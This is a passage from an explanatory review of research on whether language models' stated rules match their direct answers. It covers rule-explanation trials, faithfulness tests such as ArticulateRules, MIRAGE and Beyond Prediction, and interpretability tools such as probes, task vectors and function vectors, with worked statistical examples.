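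Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and excluded six who were very slow. Of the rest, 40 trained on circuits without an explanation, 62 with the model-written explanations and 42 with short ones written by experts. Everyone then answered 15 questions about which test to perform first. Five were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list, and the same strategy works for all 15.

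The score for each answer depended on how much the test would reveal. If *p* is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups that the test creates, the expected information in bits is

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*.

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, and a test that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

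The explanations made no significant difference in any of the three domains (*p* = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that the model-written explanations taught people the strategy.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, people who had read the expert explanations scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on circuits than those with no explanation, and about 1.0 higher than those with the model-written ones. The model-written explanations again made no difference. This was an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

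Ai and colleagues suggest that the model-written texts were too long. The experts' explanation of how to choose the best test is 38 words long, while the model's is more than 300 and uses invented names such as "Circuit Divider" and "Optimal Test Finder". Another problem may be that the model-written explanation of how a test divides the gates seems to reverse the direction of the current. It groups the gates that get their power only from the test point, whereas the experts' version groups the gates whose output leads only to the test point. The two versions can give different groups when branches of a circuit join, so some readers may have learned the wrong strategy.

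The language models that scored the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated the long texts above the compact templates from earlier studies, although those templates had helped people to learn. They also gave scores of 6, 8 and 9 out of 10 to one explanation that was technically wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same problem with human ratings.

### When a rule is too long to check

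As a rule gets longer, predicting its output by hand is the first use to become difficult. GPT-4's falling-block rule has four clauses and a MiniARC grid has 25 cells, so applying the rule to one grid can take up to 100 checks. A person who gets each check right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of finishing all 100 without a mistake. On a 30×30 grid, the same rule could take 3,600 checks. A computer can do these instantly, so it makes sense for the computer to apply the rule and the person to judge whether it is sensible.

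A person can often make that judgement even when the rule is hard to follow. For a ConceptARC puzzle about extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure: delete the most common colour from every row, find the shortest block that repeats in each shortened row, crop the rows to a common width, remove the empty ones, then look for repetition from top to bottom. Few people could apply this reliably by hand, but Beger and colleagues could still tell that it had nothing to do with the intended idea. A reader can likewise scan a long rule for a feature that shouldn't matter, such as a colour number, or a person's race in a rule about rearrest.

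Ai and colleagues take a rough test of length from earlier work, under which an explanation becomes counterproductive when it takes more effort to process than the problem it explains. GPT-4's falling-block rule fails this test, since most people would find it easier to look at the examples.

Some long rules can be shortened without changing what they do. When LeGris and colleagues edited a program, they automatically deleted every line that no longer affected the output. In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits. Replacing this search with a single fixed reflection left fourteen lines with no effect, and once those were deleted, the mistake was easy to see. GPT-4's four clauses can similarly be shortened to "keep a 1 if it is in the last row or between two 0s, and make everything else 0", which makes it more obvious that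 nothing falls.

This doesn't work if every clause affects the output, as in a rule that a model has kept adding exceptions to. A reader can still test each clause by running the rule on an input that triggers the clause and on a nearly identical input that doesn't.

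## Whether the model's own answers follow the rule it states

A person can read, run and repair a stated rule without knowing whether the model follows it when answering directly. To find out, researchers give a model the same examples in two separate conversations. In one, the model answers new inputs directly. In the other, it states a rule, and a program applies the rule to those same new inputs. The researchers then compare the two outputs for each input.

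The model should state its rule and give its answers in separate conversations, because a model that writes both together can fit one to the other. A close match within one conversation would reveal little about how the model answers when nobody asks for a rule.

### What agreement and disagreement show

Suppose the correct rule for a list puzzle is to remove the last occurrence of each number, so [1, 2, 2, 1] should become [1, 2]. In one conversation, a model states the rule "Keep each number that has already appeared", which gives [2, 1]. In a separate conversation, it solves the puzzle directly and also answers [2, 1]. It could have given many other wrong lists, so this match is good evidence that the rule describes the model's behaviour. A match on the correct answer would be weaker evidence, because any two methods that solve the puzzle correctly give the same list.

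On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated methods also agree whenever both are wrong. If direct answers are right with probability *p*, the stated rule is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)*.

If a model's answers and its stated rule are each right on 90% of two-option questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time. Finding 82% agreement would therefore show only that both are usually right.

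Disagreement shows that the rule misdescribes the direct answer to that input, but it can have several causes. The model may not use a rule at all when it answers directly. It may use the stated rule but misapply it. Or it may settle on a different rule in each conversation, which is quite likely because the rules that Beger and colleagues collected varied so much from run to run. Researchers can check for misapplication by giving the model the correct rule and counting its mistakes, and for variation by comparing its direct answers over several runs.

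Even if the rule matches every answer tested, it might fail on untested inputs. A perfect match also wouldn't show that the same computation produces both the rule and the answers, since two programs can give the same outputs in different ways.

### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans built ArticulateRules, a dataset with 29 kinds of rule for labelling strings of five words as true or false, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". A model can't be expected to state a rule it hasn't learned, so they also used altered strings to check that it had learned the rule. For the rule "contains the word 'receive'", for example, they misspelled the word as "recieve". A model that follows the rule should then answer "false", but might still answer "true" if it goes by rough resemblance instead.

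For each model, the researchers took the three kinds of rule that it applied most accurately. GPT-4 labelled 100% of ordinary strings and 93% of altered ones correctly. GPT-3, an older model, did almost as well, with 99% and 90%. But when the researchers asked the models to state the rule, GPT-4 did so correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 only 7%. When they offered a choice of two rules, GPT-4 always picked the right one, while GPT-3 did no better than guessing. The gap is very large, though the comparison is not exact because the three kinds of rule could differ between the models.

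The researchers then trained GPT-3 further to label strings, kept the ten kinds of rule it learned perfectly, and trained it on altered strings as well. For all ten, it then labelled more than 90% of both the original and the altered strings correctly, but it never stated a rule correctly when asked. Next, for each kind of rule, they trained it on correct explanations of the other kinds and tested whether it could state that one. Its accuracy stayed at 0% for seven of the ten kinds and passed 15% for only one.

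GPT-3 may have been following rules it could not put into words, but the training could also have harmed its ability to write explanations, since it had just practised giving one-word answers. GPT-3 may also not have been following the intended rules. When the researchers left one type of alteration (adding Markdown formatting) out of the training and then tested on it, GPT-3 stayed above 90% on only three of the ten. An accurate description of its behaviour might have been messier than the rule they wanted it to state.

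### Right answers without the right rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) made the puzzles in *MIRAGE* from short lists of digits and five basic operations, such as adding, copying and swapping. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The researchers gave each model five examples and asked it separately for the rule and for the answer to a new input.

| Lists of numbers | Correct rule (%) | Correct answer (%) |
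|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three numbers | 41 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5, three numbers | 44 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5, five numbers | 22 | 65 |
| GPT-4, eight numbers | 46 | 42 |

In most conditions, models gave the right answer more often than they stated the right rule. On three-number lists, Claude 3.5 answered 79% of the puzzles correctly but stated the right rule for only 44%, so it gave a right answer and a wrong rule on at least 35% of them.

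Li and colleagues conclude in *MIRAGE* that models' answers rarely depend on the rules they induce. They compared how often the rules and the answers were correct, but a wrong rule can also give a right answer. Suppose the true rule copies the first number into second place, and a model states that the second number becomes the smaller of the first two. Both rules give the same answer whenever the first number is smaller than the second. *MIRAGE* doesn't run each stated rule on the new input, so we don't know how many of the right answers a wrong rule would have produced.

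Another of their arguments has the same problem. They gave models examples one at a time and found that, for most puzzles, the right answer came before the right rule. They argue that a model that reasons with rules should get the rule first. But even a perfect reasoner would often know the answer first, because one answer needs less evidence than a complete rule. The rules that still fit the examples may all agree on that input. *Beyond Prediction* measured this for its yes-or-no rules. Depending on the kind of rule, the typical question had only one possible answer after 7 to 21 examples, while it took 14 to 52 to leave only one rule.

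Changing the instructions gives stronger evidence. GPT-4o got 76% of list puzzles right when it answered them directly, but only 56% when Li and colleagues told it to state a rule and then apply it. It stated the correct rule 46% of the time in both cases, so the gap between answers and rules shrank because the answers got worse. We would expect this if GPT-4o normally used a different and better method, and gave it up when told to apply the rule it stated. The longer instructions may also simply have made the task harder.

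### Answering from nearby examples

Li and colleagues propose that the other method is to adapt a similar example. If a model has been given an example in which [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], it can predict the output for [3, 4, 7] by slightly changing that output, without having learned the general rule.

To test this, they measured the distance between an example *x* and the new input *t* by the largest difference in any position:

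*d(x, t) = maxₖ |xₖ − tₖ|*.

The distance between [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] is 1. GPT-4o then received either only near examples, at a distance of at most 1 from the new input, or only far examples, in which every number differed from the new input by more than 1. Its accuracy on lists of five numbers was as follows.

| Number of examples | Random examples (%) | Near examples (%) | Far examples (%) |
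|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 78 | 46 |
| 5 | 66 | 84 | 49 |
| 8 | 76 | 86 | 61 |

Nearby examples clearly helped, but the benefit was local. When GPT-4o had answered one question correctly, its accuracy was as high as 90% on other inputs within a distance of 1, but as low as about 50% across the full range of inputs. If it had found the general rule, distance should have mattered much less.

However, someone who reasons with rules could produce the same pattern. Suppose the first number is 3 in every example, and every output begins with 3. "Copy the first number" and "write 3" both fit the examples, but only the first works on inputs that start with another number. A person who picked "write 3" would do well near the examples and badly far from them. We could tell the two explanations apart by applying the model's stated rule to distant inputs and checking whether it fails in the same way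 as the model's direct answers.

Some of GPT-4o's answers must also have come from something more general than adapting a neighbour, because it still got about half of the questions right with only five far examples.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* gives more recent evidence, from text games, that models can play well without stating the rule. Some models, most clearly Gemini 3.1 Flash, scored near zero on stating the rule but still played more efficiently than people who scored equally badly. The models may have done this by copying from the earlier games.

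A model may also pick up a regularity without stating it. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested GPT-4o on functions that swap values in pairs, so if 3 goes to 7, then 7 goes to 3. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it noted that each output could occur only once, but it missed the swapping and guessed among the unused values. Without written reasoning, the probabilities it assigned to the next word favoured the swapped value. The result is only suggestive because it rests on one prompt and a small sample. If it holds up, models sometimes use a rule that they fail to state.

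### A test in which only one rule fits

Ambiguous examples might partly explain the poor rules in *MIRAGE*. *Beyond Prediction* largely avoids this problem because its examples nearly always fit only one possible rule. It also breaks each rule into components, so we can see which part a model got wrong.

The items, with their low, medium or high attributes, either "help" or "hurt". A typical rule looks like this:

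```
x1: low, medium
x2: low, medium
x4: low, medium
```

In the first form of rule, all the conditions must hold. For example, an item might help only when its first, second and fourth attributes are each low or medium, and the other attributes don't matter. In the second form, one condition is enough. In the third, at least two of three conditions must hold, or at least three of four. The model is given the form and has to find which attributes matter, which levels each may take and, for the third form, how many conditions are required.

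The researchers tested Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B on 48 rules, with 100 or 200 examples each. The model labelled a new item with a single word in one prompt and wrote only the rule in another. Half of the new items helped and half hurt, so guessing would get 50%. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Form of rule | Direct answers correct (%) | Stated rule correct (%) | Attributes named, on average |
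|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions must hold | 72–83 | 52–63 | 7.2–7.5 |
| One condition is enough | 69–80 | 50–51 | 6.9–7.5 |
| Two of three, or three of four | 67–73 | 51–53 | 6.6–7.5 |

The models' direct answers were much more accurate than guessing, but most of the rules they stated were hardly more accurate than guessing. The true rules used at most four of the seven or eight attributes, but the models named nearly all the attributes, and no model ever named exactly the right set.

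A rule can include everything that matters and still score little better than chance if it also includes conditions that don't matter. Suppose a model states the rule above correctly but adds "low or medium" for four irrelevant attributes. An item that really helps has a 2/3 chance of meeting each extra condition, so it meets all four with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The rule then gets every "hurt" item right but only a fifth of the "help" items, for an accuracy of 60%. If an item needs to meet only one condition to count as "help", an item that really hurts has only a (1/3)⁴ chance, about 1%, of failing all four extra conditions. The rule then labels nearly everything "help" and scores about 51%. These figures are close to the ones in the table.

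The researchers say they tested the stated rules by "executing" them but do not specify whether a program or the model did this. If the model did, some of the errors could be mistakes in applying the rules. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, because the models averaged 83% when given the correct rule in the same notation.

### The paired test

Average accuracies can hide how often two methods differ on the same question, so the researchers also compared them item by item. For Qwen2.5-72B, the counts were:

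| | Stated rule right | Stated rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer right** | about 171 | 84 |
| **Direct answer wrong** | 18 | not reported |

The stated rule gave the wrong label for 84 of the roughly 255 items that Qwen had answered correctly, or 33%. It gave the right label for about 171, a number estimated from the paper's percentages. For the other models, the rule was wrong on between 32% and 39% of such items, compared with 50% for random guessing.

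To check that this was not luck, the researchers used McNemar's exact test. It ignores the items on which both methods were right or both were wrong, since those do not favour either. That leaves 84 + 18 = 102 items. If the two methods were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 102 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 84 to 18 is

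*p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀¹⁸ C(102, k) / 2¹⁰² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹*,

where *C(102, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 102. The result was also clear for the other three models, with the largest *p* at about 0.00005.

These *p*-values overstate the certainty because the test treats the items as independent. Many items share the same stated rule, so one bad rule can produce many errors. Even so, the stated rules were less accurate for all four models and all three forms of rule, so the conclusion is probably correct.

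McNemar's test also measures only a difference in accuracy, not whether the answers follow the rule. If the counts had been 51 and 51, it would have found no difference, yet the rule and the direct answers would still have disagreed on 102 items. For faithfulness, the total number of disagreements matters more than how they split. If Qwen's direct accuracy here was near its average of 79%, there were about 320 items, and the rule and the direct answers disagreed on about a third of them. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same accuracies would have disagreed on about 45%. The rule therefore agrees with Qwen's direct answers more often than unrelated answers would, but perhaps only because some items are easy for both.

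### What hints in the prompt changed

The researchers next put parts of the correct rule in the prompt. For rules in which all the conditions had to hold, naming the relevant attributes raised the accuracy of Qwen's stated rules from 63% to 95% and Llama's from 56% to 96%. With this hint, both models' stated rules were more accurate than their direct answers without it. The main difficulty with these rules was deciding which attributes to leave out. When one condition was enough, the same hint hardly helped, and the stated rules still scored between 49% and 54%.

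When given both the attributes and their allowed levels, the models usually produced a correct rule. But for the first two forms of rule, the attributes and levels are the whole rule, so the model only has to copy them.

Another experiment added one wrong level to each condition in the hint. The models could have corrected the hint by checking it against the examples, which contradicted the additions, but they mostly did not. When meeting one condition was enough to satisfy the rule, the share of completely correct rules fell from at least 81% to between 0% and 38%. The rule a model states can therefore depend more on a suggestion in the prompt than on the examples the rule is meant to explain.

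Asking the models to reason briefly first, or to criticise and revise their rules, did not help consistently. The researchers also tested two standard datasets. On MONK-1, which is artificial, the models' direct answers were 65% to 81% correct, while their stated rules were 48% to 52% correct. Llama's rules failed there by naming too few attributes, rather than too many. On Mushroom, which contains descriptions of real mushrooms, Qwen was 96% correct when it answered directly and 67% correct through its rule.

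### Rules and answers in one response

Other work, however, suggests that a model's answers can closely follow the rule it states. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had GPT-4 learn the meaning of an invented word from objects such as "medium blue rectangle". They translated its stated rules into Python and compared the output with GPT-4's own labels. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", 96.3% of the labels matched the stated rule, although only 44.1% of the final rules were equivalent to the true one. For rules that compare objects, such as "the only blue object", 95.5% of the labels in a sample matched, but none of the final rules was correct.

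GPT-4's labels therefore matched its stated rules even when the rules were wrong, which is the most informative kind of evidence. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the rule and the labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels in the same response, so a simpler explanation is that it used the rule it had just written to choose the labels.

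The reported figures suggest that GPT-4 labeled objects differently when it did not state a rule. On the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy on the "and", "or" and "not" rules was 98.7% without a stated rule and 93.4% with one. The objects were the same, so the two sets of labels must have differed on at least 5% of them.

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis from Brown University, reversed the order by having a small Llama 3.1 model label a new object before stating its rule. When that object was replaced with another that should have received the same label, the stated rule changed meaningfully about 80% of the time, even though the examples stayed the same. In a second experiment, the thesis switched the model's label between "true" and "false" before the model stated its rule, and the rule changed about 90% of the time.

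The second result is less serious than it looks, because a swapped label acts as a new example that contradicts the old rule, so the model can reasonably revise the rule. Changing the rule in response to a different object with the same correct label is harder to justify. The thesis also describes experiments that altered the model's internal activations for two rules. Altering them in some places flipped the label, but the stated rule never changed with it. These results are preliminary, and the model was poor at labelling objects and stating rules in the same response, so they may not hold for larger models.

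Whether a model writes its explanation and answer together may explain much of the conflict between studies. When models did so, the two matched very closely, as with GPT-4 here and GPT-5 on O'Brien's arithmetic puzzles. When Mittal tested models' refusal rules in fresh conversations, the match was much looser for most of them. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion. A better experiment would use one model and one set of puzzles, and change only whether the rule and the answer share a conversation.

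### Training a model to state its rules

A model that states rules badly may lack training in stating them. *Beyond Prediction* trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than the four it had tested, on 3,000 rules of the "at least two of three" or "three of four" kind. One version was trained only to state the rule, and the other was trained both to state the rule and to answer directly. The paper then tested both versions on rules that used new combinations of attributes.

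| Training | Direct answers correct (%) | Rules completely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0 |
| Stating rules only | 50 | 96 |
| Both | 98 | 97 |

Both versions also did well on the other two forms of rule, which they had not practised. After training on both tasks, 97% to 99% of direct answers were correct, and 94% to 98% of the stated rules were completely correct. Training can therefore teach even small language models to state such rules.

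It is much less clear that the trained model's rule describes how it answers. The version that practised only stating rules got 96% of them completely right, but its direct answers were no better than guessing. So a model can learn to write the correct rule without using it to answer. (It may also have forgotten how to give a one-word answer, which is the same worry as with GPT-3.)

For the version trained to do both, the rules and the direct answers must usually agree. If the rule is right for 97% of the tasks and the direct answers are right for 98% of the items, both are right on at least 95% of the items. But the training rewarded the correct output for both, so they would agree even if the model had learned two separate skills. The researchers did not train a version only on direct answers, so we can't tell whether training the model to state rules improved its direct answers.

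One way to find out would be to look at the remaining mistakes. If the model has one skill, a wrong rule it states should predict which items it gets wrong when it answers directly. Another way would be to change one skill and see whether the other changes. Researchers could train the model to answer "help" whenever the third attribute is high, without training it to state that rule, and then ask what rule it follows. If it mentioned the third attribute, it would have reported a change in its behaviour that it had never practised describing. Researchers have tried similar tests with preferences that models learn in training.

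I suspect that training the model to state rules mostly taught it a separate skill, because its direct answers did not improve. But training on both tasks at once might still lead a network to use some of the same computation for both, since finding the relevant attributes helps with each.

### Stronger models

The four models in *Beyond Prediction* date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was built to write long reasoning before answering. Models released in 2026 are far stronger. Many can also run code, and a program can search every rule in this experiment, as the researchers did. Such a model could plausibly state nearly all of the rules correctly. The gap in accuracy would then mostly disappear, but we would still need to know whether the direct answers came from the rule.

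*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that, among models that process both images and text, those that state more accurate rules also give more accurate answers. We would expect this if the answers came from the rules, but also if stronger models were better at both tasks for unrelated reasons, so comparing models cannot show which is true.

Reasoning models also make the test harder to set up. When asked for a direct answer, such a model may work out a rule in its written reasoning and then apply it. Its answer may well then follow a rule, but it is not a direct answer in the sense used here. Researchers would have to either turn the reasoning off, which might make the model behave differently than in normal use, or compare any rule in the reasoning with the one the model states when asked.

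## Looking for the rule in the model's activations

A model may follow a rule that it states badly or not at all. GPT-3 may have done this when it labelled strings of words correctly but could not explain how. Researchers can look for such a rule in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a prompt. The network splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. People can't recognise a rule by reading these numbers, but a small classifier can learn to detect signs of one.

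### Building a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish prompts that call for the first item of a list from prompts that call for the last. Each prompt gives a few examples, such as "7, 2, 5 → 5", then a new list and an arrow. We can test this with a linear probe, which takes four steps to build.

1. Run the model on several hundred prompts of both kinds. Save the activation at the final arrow, from the same layer each time.
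2. Label each activation "first" or "last".
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
4. Test the classifier on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

If *h* is the activation, the classifier has a weight for each number in *h* and one constant, *b*:

*P(last | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))*.

Here *w·h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight in *w* and adding the results. With more than two operations, the probe has a set of weights for each operation and picks the operation with the highest score.

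Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two "first" prompts give (1, 3) and (2, 4), and two "last" prompts give (4, 1) and (5, 2). The weights (1, −1), with *b* = 0, separate the two groups, because *w·h* is −2 for both "first" prompts and 3 for both "last" prompts. A new prompt with the activation (4, 2) scores 2, so the probe gives "last" a probability of 0.88.

The test prompts should differ from the training prompts in their numbers and lengths. If every "last" prompt contained longer lists, the probe could score perfectly by detecting length.

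A probe gives a score for a property that the researcher chose. We could train one to separate `remove_last` from `keep_repeats`, using prompts whose examples fit only one of the two rules, then apply it to the four printed examples that fit both. But if the model was following a third rule, such as putting the largest number first, the probe would still divide its probability between those two. A rule stated by the model can name a property that the researcher hadn't thought of. The probe's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model's ability to put the rule into words.

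### Information that the model may not use

A probe can score well without revealing how the model works out its answer. The probe may have learned the task itself from its training labels, or the activation may contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on two sets of labels for the same words to check how much a probe can learn by itself (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). The real labels were parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever that word appeared. ELMo, the language model they studied, could not have learned these random labels, so the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

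| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with a much narrower middle layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real labels. But the second probe learned arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

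A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the assumption that activations contain nothing relevant to random labels. This assumption is wrong because an activation often reveals which word it belongs to, and the random labels in a control task depend only on the word.

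A control also has to account for any shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would lead to a correct answer when patched in. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes still beat it. For list puzzles, a similar control could shuffle labels among prompts with lists of equal length.

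Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers can push the activation along the probe's direction and watch the output:

*h′ = h + αw*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. In the invented example, adding 3*w* to the "first" activation (2, 4) gives (5, 1), which the probe labels "last". If the model now returns the last item, the direction affects its answer. If it still returns the first, the model may not use this information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. A strong push can also disrupt the network in general, so the fair comparison is an equally strong push in a random direction.

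A probe can identify the task from an activation even when changing that activation doesn't change the task the model performs. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one of eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals. Their probe assigned an activation to the task whose average activation was nearest. At the last token of the examples, it identified the task every time. But when they replaced that activation with another task's average, the model never switched tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero in a middle layer didn't hurt the model's performance either. The probe's perfect score may have been easy to get, because the last token belongs to an answer such as "CAT", whose capital letters reveal the task.

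### Moving a task to another prompt

Other interventions suggest that models do compress the examples of simple tasks into something that works like a rule. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples followed by an irrelevant input, and saved the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They called this a task vector. Next, they gave the model a real input and an arrow, with no examples, and put the task vector in place of the arrow's own activation. If *S* is the set of examples and *x* the new input, their account is

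*θ = A(S)* and *y′ = f(x; θ)*,

where the early layers (*A*) turn the examples into the vector *θ*, and the later layers (*f*) apply it to *x*. This has the same form as an interpreter applying a stated rule, but with a vector where the text would be.

Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their normal accuracy. Without the vector or any examples, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override the examples. When the correct answer in the examples was the last item of a list, a model gave the last item 95% of the time. After the researchers inserted the vector for "first item", it gave the first item 78% of the time.

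These results count against the idea that models answer only by adapting the nearest example, because the second prompt contained no examples to adapt. But every answer was a single token, and many of the tasks, such as naming capital cities, drew on what the models had learned in training. The number puzzles where GPT-4o seemed to rely on nearby examples were harder.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer showed the task, and substituted the average for one head at a time. A head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

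*effect = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)*.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Adding it to the model's activations on prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model. Todd and colleagues counted only inputs that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began by asking what a word means, it gave the opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

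### What the vectors contain

Later studies have made these vectors look less like abstract rules. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts as a single example blended from all the others. In the simplified network they analyse, a blended example with input *x*ᵥ and output *y*ᵥ leads to the prediction

*y′ = c (x*ᵥ *· x) y*ᵥ,

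where *c* is a constant. Since *x*ᵥ · *x* is just a number, every prediction is a multiple of the same *y*ᵥ. A vector of this kind cannot represent a task that sends different inputs in unrelated directions. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would therefore fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and found the failure in real language models. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) supports the idea of a blend. It found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the separate examples, with more weight on those that make the task clear.

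The vectors also depend on the format of the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made function vectors for "opposite" from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions. They also made "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The table shows the token whose probability rose most and the size of the rise in percentage points.

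| Format of the original examples | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The concept vectors are closer to what a stated rule expresses, since "give the opposite" means the same in any format. But the heads they come from are mostly not the ones that cause the model's answers. In each of four models, the two kinds of vector shared at most four of their top 20 heads. Someone who found the concept in the activations could easily mistake it for the mechanism that produces the answers.

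Cheng and Zhang reached a similar conclusion about format, arguing that the activations encode a template for the output. When they replaced the activations at all the example tokens at once, Llama switched tasks in 96% of trials for one pair of tasks, but the average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%. Adding just a full stop to the answers blocked the switch between two versions of the same task.

Cheng and Zhang's failure to switch tasks at a single token seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who succeeded. The choice of token probably explains much of the difference. Cheng and Zhang made their single-token replacements at the end of the examples and the start of the new input, whereas Hendel and colleagues used the arrow just before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to form only just before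 an answer, at the colon in its prompts.

A model may also use different parts of its network when given a rule in words than when given examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, made function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. Of the top 20 attention heads for each, only seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. A stated rule becomes an instruction once someone puts it back in the prompt, so a model that follows it correctly may not be doing what it did with the examples.

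Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more overlap by choosing heads differently. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembles and kept the heads whose words named the task. When the task was to give opposites, these words included "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Inserting the heads' activations into prompts that lacked the task recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

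This is about as close as anyone has come to finding a stated rule inside a network, but the words at most hint at the rule. For naming capitals, one head produced "cities", which would fit "name the largest city" just as well. The selection was also lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a prepared list on at least 10% of prompts.

### How grid puzzles group inside a model

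Most of these tasks map one word to another. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf and colleagues also looked for structure in models' activations on their 1,600 grid puzzles. A program built each puzzle from a layout (the objects on the grid), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (such as recolouring, removing or moving them). The researchers therefore knew every part of the intended rule, as well as the puzzle's concept, such as "inside and outside".

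They saved the activation at the closing bracket of the third example, when the model has read all the examples but not begun its answer. For each puzzle, they averaged this activation over eight different sets of examples, then subtracted the average over all puzzles. Finally, they measured how often a puzzle was closer to another with the same label than to one with a different label. Random activations would score 50%. The scores below are for layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, where grouping by action was strongest.

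| Label | Same-label puzzle is closer (%) |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 |
| Concept | 64.5 |
| Layout | 62.5 |
| Selector | 57.7 |

In the early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by layout. By the middle of the network, two puzzles that both involved moving objects tended to be close together, even if they tested different concepts. Visual similarity did not fully explain this. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grids, the score for action fell to 71.6%, while a comparison based on visual features alone scored 60.0%.

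The groups in the activations show a similarity across hundreds of puzzles, while a stated rule covers only one. This similarity also doesn't depend on how the model words anything.

They can't show which rule the model uses, though. The labels describe the rule the program built into the puzzle, and the model may have inferred a different one. Shortcuts are especially hard to detect this way. For example, Gemini's rule about colour numbers and the intended rule about top and bottom both remove two shapes but differ in the selector, which the activations separated least well. The model may also switch to a different rule in the long written reasoning that follows.

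The groups also don't show that a model can apply a rule. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained only on these puzzles grouped them by action even more clearly (86.2%), yet it got only 17.6% of the test grids right. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and suggest shifting a puzzle's activation towards another group to check whether the model starts to perform that group's action.

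### Turning activations into features and words

A probe needs new labels for every property, but three other tools can report on many properties after one round of training.

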